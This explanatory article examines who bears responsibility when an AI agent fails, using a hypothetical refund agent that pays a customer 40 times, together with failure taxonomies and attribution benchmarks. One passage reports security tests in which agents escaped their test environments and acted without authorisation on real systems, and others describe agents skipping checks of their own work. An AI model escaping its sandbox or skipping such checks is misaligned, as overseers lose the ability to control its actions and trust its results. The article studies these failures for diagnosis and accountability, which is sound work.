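# Who is responsible when an AI agent fails: how responsibility is divided across development stages and organisational levels

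## What does it mean to be responsible for an AI agent's failure?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out actions through software tools over many steps. Because an agent can file an expense claim, rewrite a company's code or send a customer money, its mistakes can take effect before any person has looked at them. People often misunderstand each other when they discuss who is responsible for such mistakes. Several companies, and several teams within each company, usually contribute to a single agent. "Responsible" can also mean holding a particular job, contributing to the outcome, deserving blame, being legally liable, or having a duty to explain one's actions.

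*Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic AI as a socio-technical system, whose behaviour is produced by algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms together. A failure in such a system can therefore include an alert that nobody reads as well as a programming error.

### The parts of an agent and who supplies them

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides an agent into four components, with travel expenses as the example. The model supplies the general ability to read a receipt and plan the steps of a claim. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule to flag any expense over $100. Tools are the services the model can use. Without them, it can read the receipt but cannot file it. The environment is where the agent runs, and the files, websites and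 systems it can reach.

Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, defines the harness more broadly, as all the software between the model's output and an action in the world, including memory, approvals and recovery after an interruption. This broader definition is more useful for questions of responsibility, because the company that writes the instructions normally also decides which tools, memory and permissions the model gets. Liu cites WildClawBench, a test that runs the same tasks with the same files in different harnesses, as evidence that changing only the harness can change the result, so a bad result is weak evidence that the model is bad.

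The company that trains the model is the model developer. An agent builder combines the model with a harness and tools. A deployer puts the agent to work and gives it access to real systems, such as a customer database or a bank account, and a user gives it a task or supervises it. (Statutes define providers and deployers in their own terms, so a company's legal label can differ from its everyday one.)

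One company can fill several of these positions. OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent, writes the harness and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent runs. Most agent builders do not do all three. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that most relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran their own models.

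The Breeze agents from HubSpot, a business software company, are a more typical case. OpenAI provides the models, HubSpot supplies the software around them, and the business customer fills in prompt templates and decides which actions need a person's approval. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as "a joint product of the platform and the business user", and add that neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

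### The four stages of a lifecycle

Engineers commonly divide the life of a system into stages, and for agents four are enough: requirements, design, development and operations.

At the requirements stage, someone decides what the agent is for and which outcomes it must avoid. The deployer usually sets limits such as how much the agent may spend on one customer, since the money and the customers are the deployer's. Mistakes at this stage are hard for anyone else to catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, argues that when a specification permits a harm or omits the case, no test of the software itself can reveal the flaw, and only the owner of the requirement can judge it. That seems right about testing, though an experienced supplier may well ask about a missing limit before writing any code.

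Design covers the choice of model, tools and permissions. The agent builder's engineers usually decide, for example, whether a payment tool should refuse a second identical payment. But Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, including Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer guardrails as optional modules, which leaves part of the design to the customer.

Development means training, coding and testing. The agent builder's testers decide which failures to simulate before release. The model developer made its own decisions long before that. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing rather than assuming.

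A typical decision in operations, which covers running, monitoring and repair, is who receives the alerts and who may switch the agent off. The deployer's managers normally make this decision, but they can use only the controls the builder gave them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents in the index, and on some business platforms the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

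The stages also repeat, with one organisation's cycle nested inside another's. A model developer sets requirements for a model, designs it, trains it and releases it before an agent builder can choose it for a product. A deployer's own cycle begins after that, with a model whose training is over. Staufer and colleagues note that underlying models such as GPT-4 are older than most of the agents in their index. A shop that wants an agent to behave differently after a failed payment can change the agent's instructions or complain to its supplier, but it cannot add a requirement to the model's training. The model developer also trained the model without knowing that the shop existed.

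The earlier cycle continues after the later one starts. The model developer is still in its operations stage, where a price change, an outage or a decline in safety affects every agent that depends on the model. Releasing a new model version is part of routine operations for the developer, but it may send the agent builder back to testing. Saying that a failure began "in development" is therefore incomplete without saying whose development.

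The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, has a section on allocating responsibilities within and outside the organisation. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), the allocation should span the lifecycle and cover developers, deployers, operators and end users.

### The refund example

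In a hypothetical case, an online shop owes a customer £200 for returned goods, and its agent pays the refund 40 times.

The shop had asked a software vendor, the agent builder in this story, for an agent to handle refunds. The shop set no cap on the total that one customer could receive. The vendor wrote a payment tool that does not detect repeats, so it treats a second order for the same refund as a new one. The vendor also released the agent without testing a timeout, which is when a program stops waiting for a reply that has not come. When a timeout occurs on a £200 refund, the payment goes through but the confirmation does not arrive in time. The agent has no record of success, so it orders the refund again, and the same failure keeps recurring. At the fifth payment, the system sends an alert to a mailbox that nobody at the shop is in charge of. After 40 payments, the customer has £8,000.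 The first payment was due, so the loss is 39 × £200 = £7,800.

The case is fairly plausible. Liu lists repeated actions after an interruption among the practical failures of long-running agents, and IMDA uses the example of making a payment to show how an agent's ability to change things can be both useful and harmful.

| Stage and party | What was missing | Loss if this alone had been different |
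|---|---|---|
| Requirements, shop | A total cap per customer | £0, with a cap of £200 |
| Design, vendor | Detection of repeat payments | £0 |
| Development, vendor | A test of a timeout | £0, if the vendor had then fixed the fault |
| Operations, shop | An owner for the alert mailbox | £800, if the owner had stopped the agent at once |

Such disputes are hard to settle because both sides can be right, as the right-hand column shows. The shop can truthfully say that a competent payment tool would have prevented the whole loss, and the vendor can say the same of a sensible cap.

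### People, organisations and public authorities

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) identifies three questions that remain no matter how much work agents take over: who allowed the action, who judges whether the result is reliable enough, and who bears the remaining responsibility when there are consequences. In the refund example, the shop allowed the payments and the vendor judged the tool reliable. Within those companies, particular people made the decisions. A manager at the shop approved the request without a cap, and a team at the vendor released the tool.

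The micro level of responsibility covers individuals and teams. The macro level covers whole organisations, the relations between them, and public authorities such as regulators and courts. For the ownerless mailbox, the micro-level question is which member of the shop's staff should have been responsible for it. The macro-level questions are whether the contract left monitoring to the shop or to the vendor, and whether any regulator required monitoring.

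Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, uses a matrix of four levels: micro for individuals, meso for organisations, macro for governments and meta for global norms. A company's failure to supervise its agent is a meso-level matter in this matrix but a macro-level one in the two-level scheme. Using four levels has the advantage of separating a company from the authority that regulates it. The two-level scheme is simpler and highlights the contrast between a person and an organisation, which much of the argument about agent failures concerns.

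How an organisation's responsibility relates to that of its members is a philosophical question. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats institutions as capable of moral responsibility, but only in the sense that it ultimately comes down to the people in them. Where nobody can tell which individuals acted or failed to act, the paper suggests attributing the decision to the institution in the first instance. This is a sensible way to start an inquiry, but an inquiry that aims to prevent a repeat should go further.

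### The senses of "responsible"

Porter and colleagues start with the sentence "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" and show that each of its three parts can vary. The actor may be an individual, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. Asking who is responsible for "the refund failure" doesn't specify which occurrence is meant. The vendor may be responsible for the missing test but have nothing to do with the mailbox.

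The phrase "is responsible for" can also mean different things. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, Porter and colleagues distinguish role, causal, legal and moral responsibility.

**Role responsibility** is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position. It exists before anything goes wrong. A tester at the vendor must test the payment tool even if no payment ever goes astray, and so has role responsibility without causal responsibility for any harm. Porter and colleagues ask that such roles be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer's role fails the last condition if they are ordered to deliver on time whatever the state of the safety tests. AI systems have role responsibility only in a limited sense. On this account, an agent can have the task of paying refunds, but it has no moral or legal duties and no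 liability, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

**Causal responsibility** means having contributed to an outcome, with or without fault. Porter and colleagues use the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The timeout, the missing repeat check and the missing cap belong to such a set. So does the customer's request for a refund, because the agent would have paid nothing without it. The customer therefore helped cause the loss, but did nothing wrong by making the request. The test does not rank causes, and what counts as a cause depends on which outcome is being explained. The neglected alert helped cause the 35 payments after the fifth, worth £7,000, but not the four surplus payments made before anyone could have read it.

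**Moral responsibility** for a failure requires that the actor was a cause of it, could in practice have done otherwise, and was in a position to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the difference between cause and blame with a fictitious crewless cargo ship controlled remotely from shore. The operator sees a collision coming, but the connection drops before the operator can change course, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. Salt covers its poorly maintained cameras, its collision-avoidance system fails to classify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator's failure to send a command is one of the causes, but it is not morally attributable to the operator, who had no means of sending one. If the operator could have raised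 an alarm with the other crew and did not, that is a separate omission, which may be judged more harshly.

Accident investigators worry that identifying a cause will be taken as assigning blame. NHS England has advised patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" because of its association with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues answer that causation is necessary for blame but never sufficient, so an inquiry can trace causes freely as long as it keeps that in mind. The reverse problem arises when many contributors each fail some condition of blame. This leads to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little, and to the alleged responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

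**Liability** is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. In negligence, the most common ground for compensation claims in English-speaking legal systems, the claimant must show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the duty's scope. Liability does not require moral fault, since an employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed, however careful the employer was. A party can also be morally at fault without being liable. If the vendor had knowingly released an untested payment tool but no timeout had ever occurred, its decision would still deserve criticism, but nobody could claim in negligence because there would be no harm.

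### Accountability

**Accountability** is the sense of responsibility that people use most loosely. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review in which almost half the papers used the word without defining it. Like many others, it builds on a definition by Bovens, a scholar of public administration. His 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist.

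Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that the actor could face consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that without possible consequences the actor is only providing information. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. Under this definition, a vendor that publishes an incident report on its website has been transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum can question it or act on its answers.

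Someone can be accountable for a failure without being liable for it, or the reverse. The shop's operations manager may have to explain the mailbox to the managing director and lose a promotion over it, without owing anyone money. The vendor might settle the £7,800 under a confidential agreement without explaining anything. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving blame, which doesn't require a forum.

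Bovens's later *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a quality we praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement that lets a forum call the organisation to account. A company that describes itself as accountable is claiming the virtue, and whether the mechanism exists is a separate question of fact.

O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) find the picture of an actor before a forum too narrow, and add other settings, including a "bazaar" in which accountability grows out of everyday exchange. Their criticism is fair for trade between companies, since a shop can drop a vendor without hearing its explanation, and the vendor still loses business. But the narrow definition has a practical advantage for agent failures, because one can check each of its elements to find out which is missing.

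It also helps with the harder question of whether an agent can itself be held to account. Nguyen and colleagues, who reviewed 67 articles, list "algorithmic actors" beside individuals and organisations among the entities that the literature considers holding to account. An agent can produce a record of its steps and even answer questions about them. It is much less clear what consequence it could face, since it has no money, job or reputation to lose, so the obligation passes to the people and companies around it. Giving someone a title is not enough to meet that obligation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that accountability requires a person with real authority over the lifecycle, and with the information, competence and time to use it. Naming an owner for the shop's mailbox would have achieved little if that person had no way to stop the payments.

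## At which stage of an agent's life do its failures begin?

In the refund example, the first sign of trouble was an alert at the fifth payment, well into operations. Long before that, the shop had left out the cap and the vendor had released a payment tool that could not detect repeats. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, distinguish the stage where a failure appears from the stage where the condition that enabled it was introduced. An agent that recovers badly from an error in live use may have had weak training or overly broad permissions, or an interface may have changed after release. Chen and colleagues warn that treating every such failure as bad reasoning at the moment of action hides where a control would have worked.

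Conditions introduced at several stages can enable a single failure, as they did with the refund loss. Knowing where each condition arose helps settle responsibility only if we also know what the people at that stage could have known.

### Requirements

The simplest way for a failure to begin at this stage is for nobody to set a limit, as with the shop's missing cap. Another is for nobody to decide when the agent should stop or ask for help. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, with permitted tools, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping and a list of actions that need a person's confirmation. The shop could have written most of that list without knowing anything about language models, since it knew what its customers had paid.

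Requirements can also emerge late, because people discover what they want by using what has already been built. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a test made of 61 programming tasks in which a simulated user adds requirements over two to eight stages. In one task, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. A line that doesn't reroute becomes a defect in the agent's work only after the user has asked for rerouting.

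Feng and colleagues also judged how many of the later requirements an agent could have anticipated. Of 147 groups of requirements, 85 depended on information or a discovery that was unavailable earlier. Another 42 followed a direction that earlier requests supported, but only 16 of those were definite enough to build early at little risk. The researchers wrote the tasks to unfold in stages, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary projects. Still, a requirement may seem obvious after a failure even if the builder could not have known about it beforehand. The shop, however, could have anticipated the cap.

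### Design

Design failures often begin in the prompts, the written instructions given to the model. *Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examines agents built on Dify and Coze, two platforms where builders connect ready-made blocks on a screen. Poorly designed prompts were one of the two most frequent causes of failure. When the researchers inserted a prompt defect, the agents failed about 90% of the time.

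The order of the steps can also cause failures. Two of the Coze systems, one for market research and one for in-depth searches, were very long chains in which each step relied on the ones before. Ma and colleagues say these two systems account for most of the difference between the platforms in failures caused by unreasonable dependencies. A builder can see such a chain on the screen before the first run, so this is one of the easier causes to foresee.

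Permissions are a third source of failure. Chen and colleagues compare a mouse click with a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. The command is often easier to log, but one mistaken command can do as much damage as many clicks. An engineer choosing between them can't predict when the model will err, but can work out the worst damage each tool allows.

Other design choices, such as the harness, are much harder to judge from a specification. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19% of the tasks in one harness and 40% in another.

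### Development

Training leaves gaps in what a model knows. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the decisive error came from missing knowledge of the subject, a tool or an API (the interface through which one program calls another). A model developer knows these gaps exist but cannot know which of them will matter when the model is connected to, for example, an unknown shop's refund tool. The agent builder can find out by testing the model with the tools it intends to sell it with.

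Builders mostly test whether an agent does its job, and much less often what happens when something around it breaks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites evidence from open-source agent projects that only 7–8% of tests cover matters such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those concern security. To test for a timeout, the tester has to make a tool fail on purpose, and current agent frameworks rarely provide a way to do so. The vendor in the refund example skipped a test that many others skip, but it could still have foreseen the timeout, because engineers have long injected faults into ordinary software to find problems like this.

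A passing test can also be misleading. Models choose their words and actions partly at random, so an unchanged agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. A tester who sees a refund work once has learned fairly little about how reliably the agent handles refunds.

### Operations

Some failures begin after release because the world around the agent changes. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component has failed on its own. Whoever replaced the procedure knew the old one was obsolete, but may not have known that an agent was still using it.

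Changes at other companies are harder for a deployer to predict. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) contrast two failures in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. In one, an agent sends a valid request to an API that has changed. In the other, an agent keeps retrying a failed call and ignores the error message. The user sees a failed tool call in both cases, but the first failure calls for someone to monitor the API for changes and the second calls for a limit on retries.

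Even a small failure can last a long time if the system keeps poor records. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for information. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the agents were writing bad queries, choosing poor sources or running into faulty tools, and found the causes only after it began tracing live runs. Users reported the problem during operation, but diagnosing it depended on a design decision about what the system would record.

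Updates also create a risk, because a new version can reach an agent halfway through a task. Anthropic's team ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one. A team that schedules its own releases can foresee this problem more easily than almost any other operational problem.

### Why failures surface late

An error stays hidden until something compares the result with the intended one. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At the second step, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished work.

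That run was an extreme case of a common pattern. Across 1,184 failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7. No run recovered after about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. The annotators identified the decisive error in hindsight, which probably makes it look clearer than it was. But a different method gave a similar result. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) compared the patterns of successful and failed coding runs and found that they first diverged 8.7% of the way through in one dataset and 15.4% in another.

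All of these steps take place in operations, so they are not direct evidence that failures begin at earlier lifecycle stages, but they do show what makes an error visible. Zhao and colleagues had a second model watch runs in progress and flag those that could no longer recover. It caught 3% of the failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement when it was given only the task's name, and 22% when it was also given the requirements. If nobody has written the requirement down, as with the refund cap, even a perfect monitor has nothing to check the payments against.

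The stage at which a fault enters also affects how easy it is to notice. Ma and colleagues inserted one type of fault at a time into their systems. An unavailable service stopped the run in 88.1% of cases and spoiled the result without stopping the run in 3.2%. A prompt defect stopped 5.3% of runs and spoiled the result in 84.8%. Staff on duty will notice an outage within minutes, while a badly written instruction may produce plausible but poor answers for weeks. An organisation that counts failures by its alarms will therefore tend to overestimate how many of them begin in operations.

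A 2026 revision of the same paper examines how errors travel between nodes through natural-language messages, tool calls and the logic that controls the workflow. An error can also begin at one lifecycle stage and appear at another without leaving its node. For example, a bad prompt can cause its own node to fail months after someone wrote it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on groups of agents, lists the revision as "FailCycle" and the original as "AgentFail", as if they were two methods. Because they are versions of one paper, FailCycle does not independently confirm AgentFail.

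### What studies of failed runs have counted

The best-known classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It covers systems in which several agents work together. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model sorted 1,642 traces, or step-by-step records of runs, from seven frameworks into MAST's 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups of modes: system design issues, such as a missing stopping condition; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another has reported; and weak or incorrect checking of results. MAST also places each mode before, during or after the task is carried out, but these stages cover a single run, which is much shorter than a product's lifecycle.

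AgentFail looks for causes more directly. Ma and colleagues ran 1,387 test cases through ten systems and collected 293 failures, plus 14 that users had published. Three specialists read each record to find the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. The team then tested matching repairs for the more frequent causes, and these usually worked. Most causes were at the level of the single agent, where limits of knowledge or reasoning and prompt defects each accounted for more than 50 failures. Causes in the workflow (the connections between nodes) were less common, and platform faults were rarer still.

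Feng and colleagues examined every failure in the main version of FeatureLoop, in which the user added requirements and reported defects. Twelve models attempted 61 tasks each, and 263 of the 732 runs failed. In 75.3% of those failures, the agent either did not test what the user would actually do or tested something else in its place. One agent, for example, tested an internal routine for merging data while the live service still used the old code. Late requirements were only part of the difficulty. Agents finished 40.3% of the tasks when they received the complete specification at the start, compared with 51.6% when the requests came in stages and 64.1% when the user also reported defects. The staged versions gave them more attempts, which may explain much of the difference.

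| Study | Sample | Models | Who assigned the labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, as summarised in *The Ineliminable Anchor* | 1,642 traces | From 2025 or earlier | A language model | 14 modes in three groups |
| AgentFail, by Ma and colleagues | 307 failures | Those inside ten Dify and Coze systems in 2025 | Three specialists | Causes within a single agent were the most common |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed runs | Seven, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Two people, from a model's draft | 57.9% misused available information, 32.8% lacked knowledge or skill, 9.4% met outside obstacles or had other causes |
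| FeatureLoop, by Feng and colleagues | 263 failed runs | Twelve, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 | The research team | 75.3% skipped or replaced the check that mattered to the user |

Only FeatureLoop tested models close to the current frontier. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not remove all the failures in MAST, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. FeatureLoop used single agents, so it doesn't test this, but it does show that strong models still fail to check their work properly. GPT-6 Astra finished 72.1% of the tasks with both kinds of feedback, the best result of the twelve, and missed checks of the user's path were the most common of its 17 failures.

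The mix of causes also varies a lot between models. Programs that would not build or run accounted for 44% of failures for Hy3 (the weakest model), 33% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one of the strongest) and none for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Shares measured on 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to why an agent built on a current model will fail.

### Four levels of failure

The studies above mostly classify what an agent did. In a September 2026 paper, Pan and colleagues propose a broader scheme with four levels.

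- Technical components: the model, the data or the infrastructure fails, for instance through a wrong prediction or a slow reply.
- The operating loop: the agent picks the wrong tool, trusts outdated memory, skips a check or retries without limit, even though each single output may look plausible.
- Conduct: the agent's actions break rules on authorisation, honesty, privacy or safety.
- Network and governance: the arrangement of several agents, or the oversight around them, lets errors spread.

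One incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues cite security tests in which agents escaped their test environment and affected real systems, OpenAI's among them. The agent found a way out (components), continued past the intended boundary (loop) and acted without authorisation (conduct), and the incident showed that oversight of the test was weak (governance).

The refund failure fits the scheme fairly well. The late confirmation is a component failure, the 39 repeats are a failure of the loop, and the mailbox with no owner is a failure of governance. The conduct level is harder to apply. The agent clearly paid more than the shop owed, but it exceeded no limit because nobody had set a cap. A missing requirement can therefore make a conduct failure hard to establish.

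The levels describe what failed, whereas the lifecycle stages describe when somebody could have prevented it, and the two are easy to confuse. Deloitte Australia prepared a report for the government that contained nonexistent references, which Pan and colleagues class as primarily a component failure. An AI system apparently invented the references, but the firm also delivered the report without catching them. Calling this a component failure emphasises the invention of the references, which involved no human decision, over the delivery of the report.

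### From counts to responsibility

Even if most failures lie "within the agent", the model developer is not necessarily responsible for most of them. Ma and colleagues count prompt defects as agent-level causes, although the agent builder usually writes the prompt. Similarly, failures in MAST's first group, specification issues, are not always the fault of the person who wrote the specification. *LumiMAS* (2025), which monitors groups of agents, lists "disobey task specification" among these issues, but an agent can disobey a specification that is clear.

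A label also does not necessarily identify a cause, and a study of failed runs alone cannot show whether the labelled behaviour is just as common in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both failed and successful runs of newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so repetition may be part of exploring a problem. Incorrect checking distinguished the two groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

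The failures researchers find also depend on the sources they use. Li and colleagues collected 397 failures from academic papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The failures in papers tended to involve planning and reasoning, while those on GitHub tended to involve tools, APIs and infrastructure. About 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Li and colleagues caution that these counts reflect what each source makes visible and may not match how common the failures are. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found further gaps in MAST for agents that serve different people and keep their information private, because MAST is based on systems whose agents share a workspace.

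Some exclusions remove the failures that an operations team would care about. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 of them ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure or harness problems. The researchers reasonably left these out because they wanted to study the agent's behaviour. As a result, the 9.4% share for outside obstacles and other causes is a poor measure of how often infrastructure causes an agent to fail.

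The most serious omissions are causes that leave no trace in a run. A benchmark supplies the requirements and the tests, so an agent that meets them has succeeded by definition, even if a sensible customer would have wanted something more. A benchmark also has no night shift, so its runs cannot reveal understaffing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which draws on 3,211 failed runs, recovered all of its broad categories from random samples of 50 and needed about 2,000 to find nearly all of the rare ones. This is good evidence that the classification covers what appears in the traces, but no number of traces would show a researcher that the shop had nobody reading its alerts.

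Suppose a researcher had only the record of the refund agent's run. Under MAST, the obvious label would be step repetition. Under Zhao and colleagues' scheme, it would probably be a false premise, since the agent assumed without checking that the payment had failed. Ma and colleagues' method would pick out the second payment order, the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the loss. All three labels are accurate, but they identify only the agent's errors and leave out the missing cap and the ownerless mailbox, which were the shop's doing.

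The research literature as a whole leans the same way. In a November 2026 survey, Ge and colleagues sorted 355 papers on building agents into five stages, from requirements to maintenance. Testing had the largest share of the contributions and requirements the smallest. Controlled experiments were common, but evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation was more limited. Deployers usually make the decisions about requirements and operations, so dividing responsibility by counting published findings will tend to assign them too little.

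The counts are better suited to deciding what to fix. If 57.9% of decisive errors came from misusing information the agent already had, as Zhao and colleagues found, a builder has good reason to add checks before buying a more capable model. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), which deals with running agents in practice, deliberately sorts causes of failure by the engineering team that handles them. System faults go to operations engineers, model faults to machine-learning engineers, and faults in the logic coordinating the steps to the agent's developers. This gets repairs started quickly. In the refund example, the problem would go to the vendor's developers, who would make the payment tool block duplicates. But none of the three teams sets the shop's refund policy, so the agent would go back into service without a refund cap.

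## Can a failure be traced to the party that caused it?

Failure attribution means finding which step, component or party caused a particular failure. An investigator records the run, looks for the earliest error that decided the outcome, tests whether correcting it changes the outcome, and looks up who owns the component that made it. Researchers have worked mostly on finding the error and much less on finding the owner, although settling a dispute like the one between the shop and the vendor depends on knowing the owner.

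### Recording the run

An agent can deliver a wrong result without any error message, as Huo and colleagues point out, so the investigator has to reconstruct what happened. A full record of each step contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and what the environment returned.

The refund agent's record would also have to list the order to pay, the payment and the confirmation separately. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes event logs that reveal when an outside system has acted on an instruction but the agent's side never saved the result. A log that shows only 40 refund orders could equally come from an agent retrying 39 failed payments, which would have cost the shop nothing.

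*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to trace a failure when records are incomplete. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with every input, the agents' settings and the tools' logs. An AI investigator that could search the full record identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases. Without the inputs and settings, it did so in 17%. Whichever company holds the inputs therefore has an advantage. A shop that sees only its agent's messages and payments may be unable to show that the vendor's instructions caused an error.

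### Finding the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, formally define which agent is responsible for a failed run. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. The test keeps everything before the mistake, replaces the mistake with a correct action, and adjusts the later actions so that they follow correctly. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts as the cause, and the agent that made it is the "failure-responsible agent".

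The dataset built on this definition, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on real-world questions. Three experts needed 84 hours to label them, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels. When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to do the same task, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Later benchmarks define the decisive error differently. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the first failure from which the run never recovers. The paper re-examines one run from Who&When in which a coordinating agent recovered from the labelled error by handing the task from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path.

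TraceElephant also considers the agents' roles. If one agent invents a fact and the agent responsible for catching invented facts lets it pass, the label goes to the checker. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentScope, a diagnostic tool that picks the error which best explains the bad outcome. This error is often a late step, such as submitting the answer.

These rules reflect different views about responsibility. Choosing the earliest error assigns the failure to whoever started the trouble, whereas TraceElephant's rule can assign it to whoever had the job of stopping it. Neither is obviously wrong, but under a rule based on roles, an organisation could avoid being labelled a failed checker by never giving anyone the job of checking. In the refund example, nobody at the shop had the job of reading the alerts, so the rule would find no failed checker there.

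### How accurate are the methods?

AgentRx turns tool descriptions and company policies into checks, runs them on every step, and gives a language model the list of violations as evidence. On 170 failed runs in four groups, it correctly identified the failure step in 36% to 83% of cases, depending on the group. The 83% was for cloud-service incidents with a median length of three steps, where a model without the extra evidence already scored 80%.

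AgentScope converts a run into a graph and runs narrow checks on it, such as whether an action matches the purpose the agent had just stated. Bi and colleagues tested it on 303 originally successful runs into which they had inserted an error. It identified the step with the error in 28–35% of the runs, compared with at most 18% for the simpler methods.

Newer models do considerably better on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the longer runs, with 39.3%. Scores on the longer runs differ in increments of 3.6 points, which implies that only 28 were tested, so small differences between models on these runs mean little.

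Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activity of seven small open models. A simple classifier trained on this activity in one of them, Qwen 7B, picked the right step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right in 14.3% at best. They conclude that the models hold information about the error that does not appear in their answers. Part of the gap may come from the classifier's training on labelled failures, which the prompted model did not have.

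The highest score comes from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a system that contains no language model. It learns from labelled failures which wording distinguishes a decisive step from the other steps in the same run. It found 90.9% of the errors in Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When with a known error deliberately inserted into each run, and 27.1% of the errors in TraceElephant, where the failures occurred naturally.

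RecordRoute may have partly learned what inserted errors look like. It still scored 86.8% on Who&When Pro when the researchers masked the content words. On agent frameworks absent from its training, it scored 49.0%, slightly worse than always choosing the last step.

| Benchmark | Kind of failure | Best result, agent | Best result, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter runs | Natural | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
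| Who&When, longer runs | Natural | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
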